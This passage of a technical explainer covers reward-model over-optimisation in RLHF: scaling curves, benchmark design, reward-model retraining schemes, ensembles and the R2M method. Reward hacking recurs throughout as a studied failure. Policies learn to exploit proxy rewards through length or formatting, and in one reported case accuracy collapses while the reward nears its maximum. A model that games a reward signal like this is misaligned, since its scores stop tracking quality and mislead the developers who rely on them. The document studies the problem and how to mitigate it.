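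If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-N, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach.

| Responses per prompt (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sampling 16 responses gives 79% of the maximum gain, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 lowers the gold reward. For reinforcement learning with a at 1 and b at 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, where d = exp(1.5), or 4.48, and the KL divergence is 20. If training continues to a KL divergence of 100, the gold reward falls to 0.79. At about 148, it returns to its starting value.

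Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails near the start of training.

Larger proxies gave a higher peak gold reward. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward available at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N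 for the same amount of optimisation, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much the two methods have optimised.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, responses that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will on average score 1 point above the mean on gold. Gold reward then rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses outside the proxy's training data, where a cue such as length stops tracking quality. This is a reason to retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses.

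### What later work has added

The curve also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

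*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different over-optimisation. According to slides for the paper, adding more responses per prompt made the accuracy test more useful than adding more prompts did, given a fixed labelling budget.

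Kim and colleagues reduced the curve to a single number, γ. They fitted one curve to the proxy's score and another to the true reward as best-of-N optimisation increased, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-reward curve. In the best-of-N example above, if the proxy's score equals d, the area between the curves up to d = 2.5 is 1.04 and the area under the true-reward curve is 2.08, so γ is 0.5. A γ of zero would mean that the curves coincide.

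Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 responses to each. They used two versions of the true reward, one from the reward model that had done best at best-of-64 and one based on whether the answer was correct. A low γ went with better results in both best-of-N and PPO. With PPO, γ accounted for over 70% of the variation in the policies' results. But measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so they looked for a test that would give similar information with less computation. They tried 16 ways to build an accuracy benchmark, including the following.

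| Correct response | Incorrect responses | Variation in γ the benchmark explains (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o response in different styles | 0.21 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 0.94 |
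| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 |

These figures are for one of two policies, with correctness as the true reward. They use the stricter scoring rule, under which every correct response must outscore every incorrect one. The first row uses the design of the mathematics portion of the original RewardBench. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while the incorrect responses tended to be much longer, so a reward model could pick the correct one by its style without checking the mathematics. Using varied responses from several models makes that shortcut less useful.

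A closer match with γ didn't always make a better benchmark. One design had an r² of about 0.9 against γ but 0.74 against PPO results, lower than the best design's 0.83. Because γ depends on the details of the optimisation used to calculate it, a benchmark tuned to match γ can end up reflecting those details too. Kim and colleagues recommend using γ to check benchmarks, not as the target.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

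σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both limits have an intuitive explanation. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ × √(2 log N) above the mean, and choosing it gives a KL of roughly log N, so the gain grows with the square root of K. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so the policy can at best find the best relevant response among those 2M. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of useful data, further optimisation can't reliably find better responses. Under this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more KL.

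Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. Over that range, √(log M) grows from 2.53 to 3.55, a rise of 40% for 500 times as much data. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels included random errors. The results are strong evidence that the highest gold reward grows very slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or use human labels, and the assumption of independent rewards rules out a proxy that generalises from one response to similar ones.

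### When the judge is also a model

Unlike accuracy on old responses, an over-optimisation curve can show when a proxy reward diverges from the gold reward, but it can't show whether the gold reward is right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and warn that errors in different reward models may be correlated. If the proxy and the gold reward both give too much credit for length, the measured reward will rise steadily as the answers grow longer. The experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues avoid it in mathematics by checking answers, but essays and advice can't be checked that way.

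Studies that train a policy often also test it with a language model as judge. In AlpacaEval 2, one of the most widely used of these tests, a GPT-4 model compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins, with partial credit when the judge is uncertain. Testing only the finished policy doesn't show whether it was better earlier in training, so a study has to test several checkpoints to find when the win rate peaked.

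The judge's preference for long answers, already seen in the experiment by Li and colleagues, can inflate the win rate. Length-controlled evaluation has become a common response to this bias, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). AlpacaEval's length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, using the difference in length as one input, and then predicts what the win rate would have been if the lengths had been equal. A 60% chance of winning a typical comparison corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to length, the corrected chance is about 53%.

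The correction applies only to length, so a policy can still gain from headings, a confident tone or anything else the judge overvalues. The judge is still a model, and model judges can also be unreliable on narrower questions. When Kim and colleagues extended their work to safety and had GPT-4o-mini decide whether a policy had refused a request, the results were too unstable to give a significant r².

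*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to large variation in the lengths of the reward model's hidden-state vectors, and counters it by pushing the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. On AlpacaEval 2, RLOO training with the resulting reward models cut response length by 40% and raised the win rate by 7%. The shorter answers make the higher win rate more convincing, because a bias toward long answers can't explain it, although other biases of the judge might.

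LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* tested reward models more directly, using human votes. The researchers had nine reward models each select preferred responses from the same pool of 128,000, covering 8,000 prompts. They used each set of selections to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting models without knowing which was which. Only the reward model differed between the copies, so differences in the votes could be traced to it. But all the responses in the pool came from the original model, before the DPO training. The votes therefore show how well each reward model ranked that model's responses, but not how well it would rank responses from a policy that keeps changing.

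## Retraining the reward model while the policy trains

If a reward model fails because the policy has started to write unfamiliar responses, the most direct fix is to train the reward model on those responses. Developers sample responses from the current policy, get them labeled, update the reward model, and continue training the policy on the new scores. When people supply the labels, this is called iterated or online RLHF, which *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes as proven in Claude and the Llama models. These updates adapt the reward model to the policy as it changes, but the reward model still scores only finished responses.

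The expensive part of retraining is getting new labels, and designs differ mainly in how they do it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated several full rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of annotators. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also simulated the annotators but updated the reward model and the policy after every small batch of comparisons. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) took labels from a program that checks mathematical answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduced DIAL, which uses the policy's new responses without labelling them.

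| Design | Source of labels | What changes in the reward model | How often | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | People, or a gold reward model in simulation | Everything: training restarts from the same checkpoint | After each full round of policy training | New labels and a new reward model every round |
| Online RLHF | The same | The existing weights, a little at a time | After every 64 comparisons | Training has to wait for labels |
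| Cooper | A rule-based check and an assistant language model | The existing weights, a little at a time | Every training step | Reference answers and extra text generation |
| DIAL | Old preference data only | A small set of added weights and two output heads | After each pass of policy training | An adversarial step that can be unstable |

### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues started with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of the policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a reward model of 70 million parameters on these labels and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. The resulting policy generated the responses for the next round. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

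In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In later rounds it stayed positive at that divergence, provided each round's policy restarted from the original model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward narrowed with each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

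Training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, prevented the collapse, so fresh responses helped even without more data. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked better, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But the training set then grew from 1,000 comparisons in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth, which meant training on 10,000 comparisons over the four rounds instead of 4,000.

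The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found may partly explain the plateau. If the best achievable gold reward grows with √(log M), the second thousand comparisons raise it by 4.9% and the fourth thousand by 1.8%.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, although it discards what the policy has learned. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the last policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to its responses becoming less varied, which leaves training with few differences to learn from. A compromise, averaging the weights from the start and end of the previous round, led to steady improvement but couldn't recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

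This is a concern for any method that updates the reward model within a single training run, because the policy never restarts and the method has to correct the reward model's errors before the policy learns to exploit them. However, the experiment used very small models, and the averaging compromise worked noticeably better with the larger of its two reward models (160 million parameters).

### More frequent updates

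Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared update schedules, using the same number of labels for each. Their policy and reward models each had about 9 billion parameters. In the offline version, the original policy generated all the responses. In the periodic version, they retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, or about eight times in 200,000 comparisons, using all the labels collected so far. In the online version, they updated both models after every 64 comparisons, or about 3,100 times in 200,000.

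Both alternatives beat offline training. The best version combined online updates with a method for choosing which pairs to label, and it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but this projection extends a fitted curve far beyond the largest offline run.

Frequent updates made training unstable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In this update rule, the training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. If that chance is 60%, the two responses get signals of +0.1 and −0.1. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse. A constant of 0.01, for example, would change those signals to +0.11 and −0.09. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint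 also helped, but gave a weaker final policy.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and determined the final win rates, so the results show how efficiently the policy learned that model's preferences. People's preferences may be harder to learn. That model also labels comparisons instantly. If 64 people worked in parallel and each comparison took two minutes, 20,000 comparisons would add more than ten hours of waiting over 313 interruptions. The total labour would still be a tenth of what 200,000 comparisons require.

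### Cooper: labels from a rule

In mathematics, a program can compare a response's final answer with a reference answer, so labels are easy to produce. But these programs often reject correct responses. On a benchmark of 1,098 responses, half of them correct, the checker Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct. It rejected the other 204 correct responses, mostly because it couldn't extract an answer from an unexpected format. Cooper therefore uses the checker only to get examples for training a more flexible reward model, which scores the policy's responses.

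The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the response, and estimates whether the response is correct. Its initial training data were 58,700 responses on which Math-Verify and a language-model judge had agreed. Each step of Cooper then works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem in the batch.
2. VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages.
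3. Cooper picks at random one response that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the result, the assistant tries again. The rewritten response is the negative example.
5. GRPO updates the policy.
6. The Bradley-Terry loss updates VerifyRM so that it scores the positive example above the negative one.

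If Cooper can't build a valid pair for a problem, it leaves that problem out of the last step. The assistant in the experiments was a copy of the policy's starting model, so it added no knowledge from a stronger model.

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are recalculated from the five scores, because the published average for the fixed reward model on Qwen (38.9%) doesn't match them.

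| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The fixed reward model made both policies much worse than when they started. Around step 120, the average reward it gave jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy on test problems collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

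VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy stayed at about 89.7% during this training, compared with 89.4% for the fixed version, yet the resulting Qwen policies differed by almost 29 points. The fixed benchmark therefore gave almost no sign of which reward model the policy could exploit.

The results are strong evidence that updating a reward model can prevent a collapse, but weak evidence that Cooper is worth the extra effort, since Math-Verify alone also prevented the collapse and finished only half a point behind. The method would be most valuable for essays or advice, but it needs a program to pick out good responses, and no program can do that reliably for essays.

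The negative examples come from the assistant, so Cooper never directly trains VerifyRM to reject the policy's wrong responses that are fooling it. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, Cooper usually has no positive example, and VerifyRM learns nothing from that problem. The check in step 4 relies on Math-Verify's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances. On the benchmark, 28% of the responses it rejected were correct, although the share should be lower among responses the assistant deliberately spoiled.

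### DIAL: new responses without new labels

DIAL keeps the old preference labels and tries to make them apply to the policy's new responses. It adds a second output head, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to distinguish old responses from new ones using the reward model's hidden states. The rest of the model learns to produce similar hidden states for both groups so that the critic can't distinguish them, while the ordinary reward head keeps learning from the old comparisons. If the hidden states of good new responses end up close to those of good old ones, the reward head will score the new responses correctly without labels for them.

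The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new responses is at most the error on old ones plus K/2 times this distance, where K limits how quickly the score can change between similar responses. But the bound uses the distance between the responses themselves, and training the reward model can't change that distance. DIAL instead reduces the distance between the responses' hidden states, which can match in the wrong way.

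Suppose half the old responses are good and half are bad, while the policy has improved until 80% of its responses are good. To match the two sets exactly, DIAL would have to place half the new responses among the bad old ones. Only 20% of the new responses are bad, so at least 30% of them would be good responses placed among bad ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model may find shortcuts of this kind, and that adversarial training can be unstable.

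Most of the experiments concern other kinds of shift. When labels came from formally rewritten posts and the test used the informal originals, using new responses without labels raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. In a harder case, where labels covered fragments of student essays and the test used whole essays, it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.58, but a model trained on labelled whole essays reached 0.86.

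Only one experiment applied DIAL during policy training. It used XSTest, a set of prompts that may sound harmful. The policy has to comply with some and refuse others. After each pass of PPO, Wu and Choudhury sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. Across three seeds, true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and ended higher on held-out prompts. Each prompt has a simple right answer, so the result may not carry over to open-ended writing.

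### When a model supplies its own labels

Another way to avoid new judgements is to let the reward model label the new responses itself. These pseudo-labels are easy to produce, but they add no outside evidence about which response is better.

Suppose a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scores response A one point above response B, which implies a 73% chance that people prefer A. If the model trains on its own 73% prediction as the target, the gradient is zero. If it instead treats A as the certain winner, training widens the gap between the scores. When A scored higher only because it was longer, the update strengthens the model's bias toward length. The policy then writes longer responses, which lead to more labels with the same error.

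A common safeguard is to keep only the most trustworthy pseudo-labels. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes one method that reuses only pairs the reward model already ranks confidently, and another that updates only when several critics agree. When five critics that are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. A confidence filter has a similar weakness, because a policy that exploits a reward model produces bad responses that the reward model confidently scores high.

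Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes from earlier experiments that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without outside preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle into a less visible form of reward hacking. Rising scores would not reveal this, because scores from different versions of a reward model aren't directly comparable.

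### Training the two models together in 2026

Much of the 2026 work on joint training replaces the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University and Tencent train a model to write a new rubric for each group of responses. A second, frozen model answers yes or no to whether a response meets each criterion, and the response's score is a weighted average of those answers. Training alternates between the rubric writer and the policy.

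The rubric writer gets part of its reward without labels. If a share p of the responses meets a criterion, the criterion earns p(1 − p). In a group of four, a criterion that two responses meet earns 0.25, and one that all four meet earns nothing. This favours criteria that distinguish between the policy's current responses, even when those responses are similar in quality. But "uses headings" could earn as much as "answers the question", and reversing every yes-or-no judgement would leave the reward unchanged. To teach the writer which differences reflect quality, the researchers also apply each rubric to a separate set of responses with a fixed, known ranking, and reward the writer when the scores reproduce that ranking.

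With 8-billion-parameter models, this approach produced better policies than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. Rubric writers updated alongside the policy also supervised it better than outdated ones. WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer search queries, and in its online tests people searched more and stayed longer than with the previous model. Those tests compared whole systems, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from updating the evaluator.

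Other designs try to control when the evaluator changes. *ARCO* (2026), a method for multi-step agents, trains a step-scoring model on the same attempts as the policy. For the first few passes, the policy learns only from whether the whole attempt succeeded, which gives the scorer time to catch up before the policy uses its scores. *EvoRS* (2026) compares candidate changes to the reward system before adopting one. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) argues that updating on a fixed schedule wastes computation because some updates come too early and others too late. It switches to training the rubric writer when rewards stay saturated, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving.

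Joint training is also possible where good examples are plentiful. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating a video generator and updating reward models, which learn to distinguish the motion in real footage from the motion in generated clips.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A different approach leaves the reward model fixed and makes the policy cautious about scores that may be wrong. Developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In this example, three reward models score two responses:

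| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Response B | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

B has the higher mean score, but A ranks higher if we subtract the standard deviation from the mean (a simple uncertainty penalty) or take the minimum (known as worst-case optimisation). Both rules reduce the reward for a response that only some of the models overrate. The scores need a common scale before we combine them, because Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's zero point arbitrary.

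In their simulation, Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds into an ensemble. Averaging their scores was no better than using the latest reward model alone. With the larger reward models, though, both the average and the minimum score improved a lot and by the fourth round came close to the results of training on all the data. Every model in the ensemble has to score every response, so scoring takes more compute with each round. Averaging the models' weights into a single model avoids this and performed about as well as averaging their scores.

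An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, such as a preference for longer responses that they learned from the same data. New labels could correct that error.

Developers can also restrict the policy's updates directly. In a preliminary study, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) let reinforcement learning change the weights only in directions that a short training run on clean examples had already used. On mathematics problems with a planted loophole, true reward was still above 0.5 after two passes over the data, whereas with ordinary training it had fallen to zero.

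Ensembles can also reduce the number of labels needed for retraining by identifying the most useful ones. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring heads to one shared reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the system requested a label for the pair whose predicted winner varied most between the heads. In one task, classifying a comment as positive or negative, the predictions varied most for "positive" against "Neutral" and least for "Positive" against "Positive sentiment", a pair whose label would have done almost nothing to improve the reward model.

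## R2M: giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

Retraining makes a reward model more familiar with the policy's new responses, but its only input is still their text. At every training step, R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model) also gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states, called policy feedback, and then slightly retrains the parts of the reward model that read them. This requires no new preference labels. "Real-time" means that the reward model keeps up with the policy during training, though it still scores only finished responses. Huang and colleagues, from Beihang University, ByteDance and other institutions, posted the method in January 2026 and presented it later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

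### What the hidden states reveal

The case for R2M starts from a comparison of hidden states. Huang and colleagues took 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback and ran each one, with its prompt, through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. At layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens to get one vector per response. They then compared every pair of responses, 9,900 with the same label and 10,000 with different labels. Pairs with the same label were more similar on average, and the difference grew with depth. They conclude that deep layers capture human preferences.

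The measurement shows only that the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses differ on average. If every vector has length 1, the gap between the two averages is about half the squared distance between the mean vectors of the chosen and rejected responses, so any consistent difference between the groups produces a gap. Chosen responses may be longer, use more formatting or come from stronger models. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4, not from people. A stronger test would train a small classifier (a probe) on the hidden states and check whether it could predict the label for new responses of matched length.

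Next, they sampled 300 of the pairs at layer 30 and scored the responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in their dialogue experiments. Responses with more similar hidden states tended to get closer scores. We would expect this from any two models that represent the same text reasonably well, so it doesn't show that the policy's hidden states contain anything the reward model lacks. Most of these pairs also seem to combine responses to different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training leaves the score offset between prompts arbitrary.

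The evidence on reward hacking is more direct. For each of 100 test prompts, the researchers hand-sorted responses from policy training into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They averaged each response's last-layer hidden states and compared the averages.

| Pairs compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two hacked responses | 0.67 |
| Two normal responses | 0.75 |
| One hacked, one normal | 0.45 |

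All 16 responses in a set answer the same prompt, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap. But people sorted the responses by reading them, so a reward model that receives only text could in principle detect the difference too.

The researchers also ran the same four responses to a single prompt through the policy as it stood at training steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. The hidden states for each response changed substantially, and because the text stayed the same, the changes came from the policy's weights. But some change is inevitable whenever the weights change, and the measurement doesn't show that the change helps tell good responses from bad ones.

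### One training step

In the dialogue experiments, a training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 prompts. It has to compute hidden states to do this, and R2M saves those from the last layer.
2. The reward model reads each prompt and response and computes its own hidden state for the last token, as a standard reward model does.
3. A small added component, called a cross-attention module, uses that vector to extract a second vector from the policy's hidden states.
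4. R2M takes a weighted average of the two vectors, and the scoring head turns the result into a score.
5. RLOO or GRPO converts the scores into advantages, and the policy trains on the batch twice. During the second pass, R2M saves the policy's hidden states again.
6. R2M recomputes the scores with the newer hidden states, then updates the cross-attention module and the scoring head. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

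Saving the hidden states in step 5 takes no extra computation, because the policy must process each response to train on it. The saved states are slightly out of date, since they come from just before the last weight update on those responses. They also take up memory. If all 512 responses were 512 tokens long and each hidden state had 4,096 numbers, the states for the response tokens alone would take up about 2.1 gigabytes per step (1.07 billion numbers at two bytes each).

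Huang and colleagues freeze most of the reward model partly to save computation. They also argue that the scoring head is the weaker part, because it learned only from preference data, while the language model learned general representations from a vast amount of text. They cite earlier work in which retraining only a network's last layer on a small dataset made the network more robust. But such retraining can remove a misleading cue only if the new data include cases where the cue and the label disagree. R2M's labels come from its own scores, so its training data may contain few such cases.

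Unlike a standard reward model, which can score text from any source on its own, R2M needs the policy's hidden states. To test R2M on existing responses from UltraFeedback, the researchers first had to run every response through the policy to get them. The same text can also receive a different score later in training, even if the reward model hasn't changed, because the policy's hidden states have changed.

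### Combining the two models' vectors

The policy produces one hidden state per token, but the scoring head takes a single vector. Cross-attention combines the hidden states into that vector with a weighted average, giving larger weights to the tokens that matter more for the score.

Three learned matrices prepare the inputs. One converts the reward model's last-token vector into a query, q. The other two convert the policy's hidden state for each token j into a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The weight on token j is

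exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, set to 2,048. If a sequence had only three tokens and q · k / √d came to 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The module averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix converts the average to the size the scoring head expects. The policy and the reward model can therefore have hidden states of different sizes and come from different model families. In one experiment, the policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the reward model was based on Llama.

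With 4,096 numbers per hidden state in both models, the four matrices have about 34 million parameters in total, or 0.4% of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

In this formula the reward model's vector affects only the weights on the tokens. Everything that the weights combine comes from the policy. Together with a linear scoring head, this leads to a simple description of R2M that the paper doesn't give. Scoring a weighted average of two vectors with a linear head is the same as scoring each vector separately and averaging the scores:

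R2M score = ω × text score + (1 − ω) × feedback score,

where ω is the weight on the reward model's original vector. R2M therefore averages two scorers that share a scoring head. One reads the text, and the other reads the policy's hidden states.

| | Text score | Feedback score | R2M score at ω = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Response B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Here the policy feedback reverses the ranking. At this weight, it can do so only if it favours the other response by more than 1.5 times the gap between the text scores. That can happen easily if the cross-attention module's vectors are longer or vary more than the original ones, so ω doesn't fully determine the feedback's influence.

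### When policy feedback enters the score

At the start of training, the cross-attention module hasn't learned to read the policy's hidden states, and its output is close to noise. R2M therefore begins with the original vector alone and phases in the feedback. At step t of a run of T steps, the weight on the original vector is

ω = the larger of ½ + ½ cos(πt/T) and a fixed floor.

For LLaMA3-8B the floor was 0.6. The cosine curve reaches it when cos(πt/T) = 0.2, about 44% of the way through training. From then on, policy feedback has its maximum weight of 0.4. For Qwen2.5-3B the floor was 0.7, so the feedback reaches its maximum weight of 0.3 about 37% of the way through and stays there.

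| Share of training completed | Weight on feedback, floor of 0.6 | Weight on feedback, floor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 50% and later | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The dialogue runs used 51,200 responses, or 100 steps of 512, so the feedback's weight for LLaMA3-8B reached its maximum at step 44. It averaged about 0.29 over the whole run. Even when the feedback's weight is at its maximum, the original vector has the larger weight. If the text scorer strongly favours a flaw such as needless apologies, the feedback has to outweigh that preference to correct it.

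The schedule also slows the cross-attention module's early training, because the gradient that reaches the module is proportional to its weight in the average. After a tenth of the run, that weight is only 0.02. An optimiser that rescales gradients, as Adam does, would offset much of this slowdown.

The weights depend on how much of the planned run is complete, not on how much the policy has changed. If the researchers had planned 200 steps instead of 100, the feedback would have reached its maximum at step 87, even if the policy had already changed a great deal by step 44. Once the feedback reaches its maximum, the weights stay constant, and R2M can adapt only through changes in the hidden states and through its own updates.

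### Training on its own rankings

R2M updates the cross-attention module and the scoring head using pseudo-labelled pairs of responses. It pairs the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses in each group and treats the first as preferred. The Bradley-Terry loss then widens the gap between their scores. With 64 prompts a step, this gives 64 pairs, and the loss does not use the six middle responses in each group.

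Huang and colleagues choose the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to make the labels more reliable, which works if the reward model's errors are random. Suppose the responses' true quality is normally distributed, and each score adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. If two responses are chosen at random, the one with the higher score is truly better 75% of the time. If they are the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight, this rises to about 96%.

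If the errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for apologies, choosing the extremes instead selects the pairs with the largest error, and the feedback scorer learns that error too.

The schedule makes this more likely early on. At the first step, the feedback has no weight, so the text scorer alone determines the winning response. The text scorer keeps most of the weight for the next few dozen steps, so the cross-attention module first learns to reproduce its preferences from the policy's hidden states. The module may then generalise differently, which could correct some errors, but nothing in the training favours corrections over new mistakes.

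Huang and colleagues reply that recomputing the scores with fresh hidden states adds new information to the training signal. As evidence, they report that retraining the scoring head on the original text scores helped less than R2M did. The hidden states do carry new information about the policy, but that isn't the same as a judgement about which response people would prefer. A policy might also learn to change its hidden states to earn a high score.

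### What the entropy term rewards

The reward model often gives nearly equal scores to all the responses in a group, especially late in training, when the policy's responses have become more alike. Huang and colleagues call this group degeneration, a term from work on training with checkable answers. They report that R2M makes it worse because all the responses in a group receive feedback from the same policy. To counter it, they add a second term, the group reward entropy, to the loss.

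The calculation has three parts. For each response j in a group:

zⱼ = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (the sum of exp(z) over the group)

entropy = −(the sum of pⱼ × log pⱼ over the group).

The values of p are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. Their entropy is high when they are nearly equal and low when one is much larger than the rest. The full loss is 0.7 × the Bradley-Terry loss + 0.3 × the entropy, so training pushes the entropy down. The stated aim is to amplify the differences between scores within a group.

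The first part of the calculation defeats that aim, at least if amplifying means spreading the scores further apart. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores before the entropy is calculated. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence, but it follows from the definitions, as some groups of four show:

| Scores in the group | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.0125 | 1.01 |
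| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0.19 | 1.21 |

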